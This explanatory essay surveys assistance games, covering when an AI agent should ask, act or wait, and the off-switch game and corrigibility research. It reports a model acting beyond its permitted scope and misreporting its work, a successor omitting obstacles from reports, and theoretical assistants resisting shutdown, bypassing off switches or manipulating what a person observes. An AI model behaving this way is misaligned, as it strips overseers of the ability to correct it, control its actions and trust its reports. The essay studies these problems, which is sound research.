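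Suppose a gift service gives its customers k buttons. Each button delivers one kind of basket, and each basket pleases certain customers. The service has to choose k baskets that please as many customers as possible. It is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some k baskets would please everyone from cases where no k baskets would please much more than 63% of customers, meaning that computer scientists expect no efficient method to exist. A learner that guaranteed much more than 63% of the best possible result could make this distinction, so an efficient algorithm probably can't offer that guarantee, even though the customers and the service want the same thing.

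Without a shared code for announcing new plans, the average shortfall from the guaranteed level shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds. Halving the shortfall then takes about 16 times as many rounds, compared with about four times as many when there is a shared code.

The proof requires that the person's preferences not react to what the players do. Without this condition, learning can fail permanently. With three possible preferences and only two signals, an opponent who picks each preference after studying the previous rounds can limit the players to a success rate of one half, even though the best fixed plan would have succeeded at least two thirds of the time. This is a worst case, since real people don't choose their preferences to defeat their assistants. But an assistant can influence what people want, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

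### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose training language models with assistance games instead of RLHF. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would simulate a person who has that task, and the assistant would receive only the simulated person's messages. At the end of the conversation, another model, given θ, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass.

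Because the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask about a task that one or two messages can't fully describe. It would also gain less from deception, since fooling the simulated person into thinking the code works would not help if the code failed a hidden test. A language model acting as judge gives weaker protection than a test, because the assistant might learn to fool the judge too.

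The closest published work so far appears to be training against simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses a language model to extract what each user was trying to achieve from real chat logs. The simulated user and a judge are given this intent, but the assistant has to work from the conversation, which is the information structure of an assistance game. The paper also identifies a weakness that the Minecraft experiments share. The simulated user determines what happens after each response, so any way it differs from real users changes the environment the assistant learns in.

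*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter language model through conversations with several simulators. Every trained version satisfied more items on a benchmark's checklists than the original model. A separate model scored each turn in some versions, and the simulated user did in others. Scoring by the simulated user loses the protection that Laidlaw and colleagues had in mind, because an assistant that fools the simulated user also earns the reward.

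The timing of help matters in these systems too. In a building task from *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches someone assemble two coloured blocks and has to come up with possible goals without a list to choose from. If it waits until the goal is obvious, it has little left to contribute, but if it commits early to the wrong goal, it can slow the person down.

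## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

A helper that is unsure what someone is building can also ask. But questions take the person's time and delay the work, and a helper that asked about everything would save nobody any effort. It has to weigh how much an answer is likely to help against the time and delay of asking.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected reward from learning something before acting. Subtracting the cost of asking, c, gives the net value of a question:

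Net value = E[maxₐ E(R(a; θ) | answer)] − maxₐ E(R(a; θ)) − c

The assistant finds the best action for each answer it might get and averages the resulting rewards, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts both the expected reward of the best action it could take now and a penalty for asking. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is a classic source for this calculation.

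Suppose someone tells an assistant to send a birthday cake to Anna, and the address book contains two Annas. Sending it to the right Anna has a reward of 10, and sending it to the wrong one has a reward of −20. If the assistant is 70% sure that the person means Anna from work, sending the cake there has an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it asked first, it would always earn 10, so asking is worth up to 9. At 95% confidence, sending the cake without asking has an expected reward of 8.5, so asking is worth at most 1.5.

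| Confidence | Expected reward of sending now | Best option without asking | Most the question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | Send nothing (0) | 10 |
| 70% | 1 | Send (1) | 9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | Send (8.5) | 1.5 |
| 99% | 9.7 | Send (9.7) | 0.3 |

When the assistant's confidence p is above two thirds, asking is worth 30 × (1 − p) before subtracting the burden of interrupting the person. If that burden is 3, the assistant should ask whenever its confidence in this range is below 90%.

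Asking is useful only if the answer could change what the assistant does, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to ask. Suppose a person wants a cake sent to Anna and knows two Annas who share a flat. The assistant may not know which one the person means, but it would send the cake to the same address either way.

The calculation depends on the assistant's confidence being accurate. An assistant that is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time will value the question at 1.5. Because asking subtracts 3, it will act without asking. Its average result will then be 1, when asking would have given 7.

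These figures hold only if a wrong delivery is final. If the bakery will redirect the van for a fee of 2, a wrong guess is worth 8 instead of −20. Guessing at 70% confidence is then worth 9.4, and the question is worth only 0.6. But this requires the person to notice the mistake in time. If they do so in only half of cases, a wrong guess averages −6, and the question is worth 4.8.

The assistant can also wait and look for the answer itself. Suppose checking past orders lowers the value of the outcome by 0.5 and gives the answer four times out of five. Checking first and asking only if necessary has an average value of 10 − 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = 8.9, compared with 10 − 3 = 7 for asking immediately.

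Holding off has a cost if the assistant keeps working in the meantime. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, put an upper limit on what an answer can be worth at time t:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. The formula treats those actions as irreversible. If the assistant has already booked a bakery and a delivery slot near one of the Annas, and C has reached 60%, a question worth 9 at the start is now worth at most 3.6.

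### How people handle it in conversation

People make these trade-offs all the time without calculating. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan (1991) describe grounding, the process by which speakers and hearers keep checking that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. The standard rises with the stakes, so a nod is enough for an anecdote, but someone taking down a telephone number will often repeat it back.

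Clark and Brennan also argue that people try to keep their joint effort low. A speaker can say roughly what she means and let the hearer ask about anything unclear, which often takes less work than composing a perfect sentence. How much she should leave to questions depends on the medium, because a quick "which one?" takes almost no time face to face but may take a day by letter. For an agent that works alone for an hour while its user does something else, asking is more like sending a letter.

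*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compares informal conversations in 12 languages from eight language families to measure how often people stop to fix a misunderstanding. On average, a listener signalled a problem about once every 1.4 minutes. The same three kinds of signal appeared in unrelated languages: an open request such as "Huh?", a request for one detail such as "Who?", and a guess for the speaker to confirm, such as "You mean Anna from work?"

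People tended to use the most specific signal they could, which left the speaker less to repair. On average, the signal and the repair together took no longer than the remark that caused the trouble. The rate of one signal every 1.4 minutes is not a suitable target for software, because it includes cases where people didn't hear a word. The preference for specific signals is more applicable to software. "Anna from work?" needs only a one-word reply, so it has a lower c than an open request for clarification.

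### Taking information out of tasks

Most tests of language-model agents give complete instructions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deliberately remove some of the information from the instructions. A language model splits a task's instructions into pieces and sorts them into four kinds: the goal, the constraints, the inputs (which file to use) and the context (who "the team" is). It also estimates how important each piece is and how easily an agent could guess it. *LHAW* gives priority to removing pieces that are important and hard to guess.

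It is hard to tell from the wording alone whether a gap matters, so Pu and colleagues ran agents on each task after removing information from it. They called a gap outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded but the results varied, and benign if agents reliably filled it in. They discarded cases where the removal had created a different task. For example, "Find me all users" is a complete request, even if the original asked for users aged 18 to 34.

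The 285 altered tasks came from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro involves repairing real programs. Agents could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that was given the missing information and answered only questions about it.

The results below are for four of the five models on the 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas. A task counts as a success if the model solved it in at least one of three runs.

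| Model | Complete instructions | Information missing, no questions | Information missing, questions allowed | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking questions recovered about two fifths to two thirds of the performance the models had lost. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked so many more questions that it gained less than half as much per question. The most common fault was poor question quality, mainly because agents packed several questions into one.

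Pu and colleagues varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability, though they did not quantify the burden of an interruption. When they told the agent that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they told it that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. That is a gain of about 0.13 points per question, compared with about 0.06 for each of the 142 additional questions it asked when the user was available. So the agent was somewhat able to pick out the more useful questions, at least when its instructions mentioned the burden of interrupting.

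### When an answer still helps

The agents in that study chose when to ask. To measure the effect of timing alone, Gulati and colleagues disabled the tool for asking questions on 84 of the LHAW tasks. Partway through each run, a message from the user supplied the missing information, for instance that the target format was CSV and not JSON. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model had needed with complete instructions.

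The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three runs succeeded:

| Missing information | Given at the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

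On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start. Most of the benefit of learning the goal was gone by 30% of the work, and all of it by 70%. This fits the idea of commitment, since the goal shapes nearly every action. The benefit of learning a missing input fell more gradually because a missing file name, for example, affects only the steps that use the file, and an agent can sometimes find the file by searching.

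Gulati and colleagues' results support checking the goal before starting work, but they don't establish a general deadline for questions. Their abstract concludes that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer at all, which is a broader claim than their figures support. In the software repairs, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. The clearest drop below the no-answer baseline is for inputs at the very end of the MCP-Atlas tasks, and that rests on 28 pairs of model and task. The benefit was statistically significant only for outcome-critical gaps, and only up to 30% of the way through. In TheAgentCompany, agents failed so often even with complete instructions that timing could hardly make a difference.

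Delay also wastes work, which a success rate doesn't measure. In TheAgentCompany, the share of actions taken before the answer that never appeared in the fully informed runs rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through the run to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. That is an upper limit on the waste, because some of those actions were exploration that may have helped.

A separate experiment tested when models ask of their own accord. Three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information:

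| Model | Sessions in which it asked | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

If the MCP-Atlas results carry over, both models that asked questions asked them far too late for questions about the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often than GPT-5.2, although it asked fewer questions. Its questions were also broader, while GPT-5.2 asked things like whether to use the fiscal or the calendar quarter. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that asking fewer questions is better.

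How often these models ask depends as much on the test conditions as on the model. When Pu and colleagues ran the same three models on tasks from TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The models ranked in the same order as in the earlier test, but their rates were very different.

### The software around the model

AM-Bench, the October 2026 comparison of ambiguous and missing instructions, found that asking rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. Huang and colleagues ran newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses. The large variation between harnesses was mainly due to one of them, NullClaw, where agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions. In the other three, the same models asked in only 8.5% to 10.7%.

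Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For every run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the average that the same model and harness achieved on that task with complete instructions.

| What was wrong with the instructions | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
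| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A missing goal does more damage than an ambiguous one if nobody replies to the agent, but the ambiguous goal is estimated to do more damage if somebody does. One likely reason is that agents notice missing information more easily than vague wording. Pu and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced details with wording such as "the file". Agents often confidently assumed the wrong file, whereas deleting the detail altogether could make them notice the gap.

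The estimates for constraints hardly change because agents rarely asked about them. A missing prohibition doesn't keep an agent from working, whereas a missing goal leaves it with nothing definite to do. The estimates are also optimistic because they assume that an agent performs as well after the answer as it would have with full instructions from the start, which the timing experiment contradicts for late questions.

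Some recent models keep acting even when they have no task description. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the description with "xxxx", kept the record of earlier steps, and let models ask for the missing information. GPT-5.6 Sol took an ordinary action in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in simulated science experiments and 94.6% in an online shop. Continuing can be reasonable, since earlier steps sometimes hint at the task. But in some responses, the model acknowledged that the task was missing and went ahead anyway.

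An agent that doesn't ask may still have noticed the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which examines agents that write research reports, therefore separates agents that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing a gap. Stating an assumption has an advantage over guessing silently. If the assistant says it is sending the cake to Anna from work, the person is more likely to catch the mistake in time to redirect the delivery.

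### Training that rewards questions

RLHF can discourage questions. Suppose raters compare two replies to the request about Anna. The first reports that the cake is on its way to Anna from work, and the second asks which Anna the person means. If 70% of raters have Anna from work in mind and prefer the first reply, while the rest prefer the second, the fitted reward model scores the first higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Training on that score teaches the assistant to guess, even though asking was worth 9 more than guessing at the same 70% confidence, before counting the drawbacks of asking.

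The comparison in this example is flawed because it counts how many raters preferred each reply without measuring how bad the outcome of a wrong delivery is. The raters also never see the rest of the conversation, where the question would have helped.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) address the second problem in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They simulate the user's answer and the assistant's next reply before deciding which of the first replies was better. On ambiguous factual questions, this improved the match between the model's answers and the intended ones by 5% over ordinary preference labels.

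*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) rewards good questions more directly. One language model, the questioner, tries to help another that plays a person with hidden preferences. A third model is given those preferences and writes an ideal response to the task. The method then trains the questioner on the questions that raise its probability of producing this ideal response. After two rounds of training, its final responses beat those of the original model on 72% of tasks.

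*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with a reward based on how the conversation is likely to turn out after each reply. For each candidate reply, the method simulates several continuations with an artificial user and averages their scores, which reflect both the finished task and how much text the conversation took. Task performance was 18.5% higher on average than that of the comparison systems. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%, which suggests that the extra interaction saved more time than it took.

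These studies give good evidence that models can learn to ask useful questions in conversation, but weaker evidence about agents. The simulated users in training were always available to reply, so the models had little chance to learn how much a question can disrupt someone who is busy. The tasks were also mostly writing and answering, where a bad draft is easy to replace. The same model asks far more often in one harness than in another, so training only partly determines how the finished product behaves.

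### When the question is about permission

Asking which Anna the person means helps the assistant find out what the person wants. Asking whether it may pay with her credit card also lets her grant or refuse permission. If the assistant is 99% sure she would agree, going ahead has an expected value of 9.7 with the original numbers. Asking first has an expected value of 9.9, because the assistant does nothing if she refuses. If the burden of asking is greater than this 0.2 difference, the assistant will skip the question and use the card without her permission, having only predicted that she would give it.

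A designer can address this by adding a large penalty for unauthorised actions to the calculation. If using the card without permission carries a penalty of 1,000 whenever she would have refused, the expected reward for going ahead is −0.1 even when the assistant is 99% confident that she would agree. Doing nothing is then better than going ahead, and asking her is worth 9.9. Alternatively, a fixed rule can require permission for some actions, however confident the assistant is. The rule is safer when the assistant is overconfident, but somebody has to list the actions it covers.

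In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after the model had trouble with what the company calls "scope authorization", according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model went ahead with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

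Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Neither news report gives test figures, so it is unclear how far the model fell short on scope or whether one change caused the other.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's advice to developers closely follows the logic of the cake delivery. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts that tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should stop to ask if the scope changes substantially, if it is blocked or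 if the user has to make a decision, and it should check before doing anything irreversible. Developers can also add a tool that lets the model send a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer, so it loses less time waiting.

A reversible assumption does little harm only if the person finds out about it in time. According to OpenAI's system card for the new model, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. If the model made an assumption because of one of those obstacles, the person may not learn that there is anything to correct.

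## Correction and shutdown as evidence about the objective

A person who notices a problem can tell the assistant to stop. An assistant with a fixed objective usually has a reason to avoid being stopped, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether an assistant that is unsure of its objective would do better to let the person decide whether to switch it off.

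In the off-switch game, the assistant is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. The assistant moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the assistant off. Both players want the best outcome for the person, but only the person knows U.

| Assistant's choice | If the person would allow the action | If the person would switch it off |
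|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | U | U |
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

### Why an uncertain assistant waits

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth U or 0, whichever is higher. If the assistant doesn't wait, the best it can do is act when the average of U is positive and switch itself off otherwise. The gain from deferring is therefore

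Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. The gain is zero when the assistant is certain of the sign of U. If U can't be negative, both terms equal E[U], and if U can't be positive, both are 0.

Suppose the assistant is about to place a large order for a party. The order is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Placing it immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the assistant waits for the person to approve or cancel it, and the person never makes a mistake, the order goes through only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

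Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whichever kind of order it is. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

This is more than 4 only when e is below 0.3. In this example, the assistant should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the assistant would be if it acted. If the assistant is 99% confident that the order is good, it should defer only to somebody who errs less than 1% of the time.

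The person's decision also has to depend on U. If lightning switched the assistant off half the time, waiting would be worth half of 4, and the assistant would do better to act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model mistakes with the Boltzmann rule, under which people rarely get important decisions wrong. If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain is

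Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the person's probability of allowing the action rises as U rises, and C is the event that the person overrules what the assistant would have done alone. The second term is the assistant's expected loss if the person overruled it at random. The first term is larger when the assistant is less certain and the person's decisions follow U more closely. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is fairly certain where to go, and the toddler's decisions are unreliable, so the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

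A designer might try to make an assistant more willing to defer by exaggerating its uncertainty. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this increased the assistant's incentive to wait but made it less useful, because it chose worse actions to propose. The loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Small changes to the game

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines three assumptions behind this result: the game has one round, the person is rational, and giving feedback takes her no time or effort.

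Suppose the assistant proposes an order in the first of 100 rounds and the person tells it to shut down. The assistant learns that this order is bad, but it has 99 rounds left to propose a better one, so it does nothing for the rest of the round and stays on. The problem is that the person could only say "yes" or "shut down". If she can also say "wait", the assistant can infer from "shut down" that she doesn't expect any of its other proposals to be worth having.

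A game with many rounds also lets the assistant propose long plans, which people are more likely to misjudge. Asking about one small step at a time makes each decision easier but means more interruptions. In the party example, the assistant can gain at most 3 by waiting, so it will act without asking if an interruption would reduce its payoff by more than that.

Freedman and Gleave point out that the assistants in their examples usually fail mildly. They pause or look for a better proposal, and are unlikely to carry out the one the person has just rejected. A commenter on their article argues that human error is a less serious problem than a wrong model of it, because an assistant that knows exactly how a person errs can still learn from her decisions.

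In the party order example, suppose the person errs 5% of the time, but the assistant believes the rate is 40%. It values waiting at 3 and acts immediately for an average of 4, although waiting would have averaged 6.5. A wrong prior can have the same effect. If the assistant assigns zero probability to a bad order, it expects no benefit from waiting, and any chance of human error is enough to make it act.

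### An error the assistant cannot see

The theorem assumes that the assistant's belief about U is correct. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this as a game in which chance draws U from a known probability distribution. In practice, programmers write the prior and the reward function, and they can make mistakes.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) works out the consequences of one such mistake. An assistant can follow a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky plan is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and recommends a plan, but the assistant chooses. In 10% of assistants, a sign error has changed the formula to 2 + 52θ.

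A faulty assistant values the risky plan at 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it chooses the risky plan whatever the person recommends and however much it learns about θ. In 5% of all cases, the assistant is faulty and θ is 1. The person then loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if the person gained 2 in every other case, the average would be −0.6.

Carey then adds a shutdown button that the person can use partway through the risky plan. The faulty assistant ignores the button because it rates continuing as better under both values of θ, so the instruction to stop can't change its decision.

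A hard-coded shutdown command works better. The person recommends the safe plan and orders a shutdown if the assistant starts the risky one. This yields 1 with a working assistant and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty assistant can take a route on which the command doesn't work, it does, and the large loss returns.

Carey considers two ways of changing the rewards to prevent this. The first is a large bonus for shutting down, but this makes the working assistant shut down too, so it does nothing useful. The second, utility indifference, gives the assistant the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. The assistant then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would reduce its expected reward even slightly, but avoids the button if doing so would bring slightly more reward, perhaps by using the hardware for something else.

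In these cases, the reward function has a sign error. Carey says an incorrect prior would cause the same problems with only trivial changes to the examples. He recommends putting shutdown in a small module whose code engineers can verify, so that shutdown doesn't depend on the whole prior and reward function being correct. The rest of the system would still need an incentive not to interfere with the module.

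### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) gives the person and the assistant different information. In its main example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The code is equally likely to be a legacy version or a modern one, and only the assistant knows which. The operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the person knows which.

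| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell which code she is approving. She does best to refuse on version 1.0, where approving earns −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it earns +2. The pair then earns 1 on average.

The assistant and the person do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits for approval only with modern code. The person then knows that any code she has to approve is modern, so she approves it on version 2.0 and refuses it on version 1.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. In the best joint plan, the assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the person even though she is perfectly rational, because this lets her infer which code it has when it waits.

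It might seem that giving the person more information would make the assistant defer more. Garber and colleagues show that it can do the opposite. In another version of the example, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit, the best plan is for the assistant to wait with both kinds of code. She approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of 1. If she sees the full version number, she can refuse code B on 1.0 and approve it on 1.1, but only if she knows that the code is B. The best plan is then for the assistant to run code A immediately and wait only with code B, which raises the average to 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always waiting.

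Allowing the assistant to send longer messages can also make it defer less. If it can send everything it knows, however, there is a best plan in which it always defers. Extra information or communication never lowers what the best joint plan can achieve, but it can worsen the result for a person who ignores what the assistant's choice to defer reveals.

In these examples, an assistant that defers less serves the person better, as measured by the model's payoff. Garber and colleagues explain that this could still be a concern because the payoff may leave out some of what the person wants. They also don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

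### What the person gets to see

If the person's decisions are evidence, an assistant can affect that evidence by changing what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that even an assistant with exactly the person's goals can have a reason to interfere with her observations, and identifies three situations where this happens.

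In one example, a person wants to install a software package and asks the assistant for a list of available versions. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but can't tell her, so its best move is to hide the incompatible ones. If it could freely explain the problem, it wouldn't need to hide any versions. A person who knows the assistant's policy also learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, since every version on it will work.

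In another example, the assistant interferes to find out what the person wants. She is choosing between two computers for a job. Both are built for ordinary processing, but the assistant makes one look as if it is built for graphics, so she wrongly believes she is choosing between two types. Her choice reveals which type she prefers, and the assistant uses this when it selects machines for her later. The assistant has no incentive to interfere this way if it and the person can communicate freely, or if she is willing to use her choice as a signal.

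In the third situation, a person who makes errors has to choose between two command settings. The worse one is worth 0 points, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual gives the better setting's exact value, while a summary only identifies which setting is better. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she earns an average of about 3.86 points with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. With the manual, she errs more often when only one point is at stake, and she loses more from this than she gains from erring less often when seven points are at stake.

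Assistance games can also give the assistant a reason to reveal problems. In another example, an installation fails half the time, and running an experiment afterwards is worth +1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the person should not run the experiment. The optimal assistant turns logging on, so she can run the experiment when the installation has worked. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work showing that RLHF can reward a system for hiding error messages.

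### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off switch is the assistant's only source of information in their game. With other sources, the assistant might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this possibility to argue against relying on uncertainty to keep AI systems under control. His objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

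Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that considers three possibilities equally likely: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. Making the right product is worth 10 and making the wrong one 0. If the AI lets people switch it off, they pursue what they want less efficiently and achieve 6. If it resists and keeps learning, it loses 1 finding out which product is right, then makes that product and achieves 9 overall.

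| Choice | What the AI expects | Result if people want none of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Guess now | 3.3 | 0 |
| Let people switch it off | 6 | 6 |
| Resist, learn, then act | 9 | −1 |

An AI that is uncertain about its objective would let people switch it off if its only alternative were to act on its best guess. But it expects a better outcome from resisting shutdown until it has learned the true objective. This is a disaster if the true objective isn't among the possibilities it started with, because no observation can raise a probability of zero.

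Yudkowsky argues that an AI can behave as if its objective were fixed before it is certain what that objective is. It will stop learning when more evidence isn't worth the time and resources needed to gather it, and then act on the average of the objectives it still considers possible. It can also predict this, so it has a reason to protect itself beforehand. Making the AI believe that it can't learn from people doesn't help, because it defers to them only if it thinks their decisions reflect the right objective.

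A more modest version of the argument is that, even with an uncertain system, designers need a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data. Many alignment researchers doubt that anyone can write one, and hoped that a correctable system would make it unnecessary. If the system is correctable only while its learning is incomplete, designers still need one. This version allows that learning may take a long time to finish, and that uncertainty may be useful until then.

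Stuart Russell, who helped develop the assistance game, disputes the premise that the AI ends up with the wrong objective. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, published by Astral Codex Ten, he says this could happen only if the designers gave the true objective a probability of zero, which they should never do. Even if they did, but included an objective that gives people 99.9% of the possible benefit, people would probably still do far better than they could without the AI. He also objects to assuming that continued observation has no downside. If observing might block a railway line or use scarce resources, the AI should ask about that too.

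Other defenders of the approach accept that a fully informed assistant stops deferring, but they do not consider this a fault. If the assistant's prior includes the true objective and its model of the human is correct, it refuses to shut down only when shutdown would be worse for the person. It would also have good reason to spend a very long time learning before it did anything drastic. These defenders think the real danger is that designers will get the prior or the human model wrong, or that competition will favour systems that act effectively over systems with accurate beliefs. They concede that nobody knows how to specify either part correctly, and that a small error might leave little margin for safety.

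Yudkowsky replies that every rule anyone can currently state would lead the AI far from human values. Even with a perfect rule, people couldn't correct the AI, though they wouldn't need to switch it off.

Both sides agree that deference ends when the assistant has nothing useful left to learn, but they disagree about whether it will be right by then. In Carey's example, a sign error, which is an ordinary programming mistake, can make the assistant wrong and also remove its reason to listen. The result that behaviour alone can't identify a person's goals also supports Yudkowsky, because more observation doesn't correct a wrong model of the human. A single block was enough to steer the pragmatic robot in the block-building task, but the shape the person wanted was already on its list of possible shapes. Uncertainty gives an assistant a good reason to defer about things its designers knew to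 leave open, but it is a poor safeguard against the designers' mistakes.

### Making deference a separate aim

Another approach is to make the assistant defer even when it is sure the person is wrong. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) adds a safety layer that removes an agent's incentive to resist changes to its objective. He proves that the layer works in a large class of "non-hostile" universes. In hostile ones, other forces may be strong enough to break it.

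Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five reward functions, in order of priority: waiting for permission, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can compensate for failing to wait.

If task rewards range from −10 to 10 and an irreversible step carries the largest possible penalty, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Suppose the person deciding on the party order makes mistakes 40% of the time. The task reward is 4 for acting and 3 for waiting. Waiting also earns 43 points for deference, while acting loses 43, so the assistant waits.

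The assistant's deference no longer depends on the person's competence, but the benefit to her still does. To guarantee that the assistant does no harm on average, Nayebi assumes that the person always switches it off when she has reason to expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself isn't harmful on average. He also proves that a system can be correctable without being beneficial, or the reverse.

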